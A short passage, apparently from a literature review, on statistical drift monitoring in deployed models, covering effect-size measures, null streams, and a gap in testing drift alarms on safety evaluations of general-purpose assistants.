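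CheXstray, MMC+ and the Amazon service moved away from using p-values alone and towards measuring the size of the change. This makes a monitor's results easier to interpret, but null streams are still needed. The simplest records, such as the angle of an X-ray, the type of scanner or the number of runs in a week, were often the most useful for finding the cause of a change.

None of the eight studies tested whether drift in a general-purpose assistant's traffic changed the result of a safety evaluation. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's deployment simulation, which used real conversations but did not test a drift alarm, and from Leong's work, which tested drift alarms on safety classifiers but used simulated streams.
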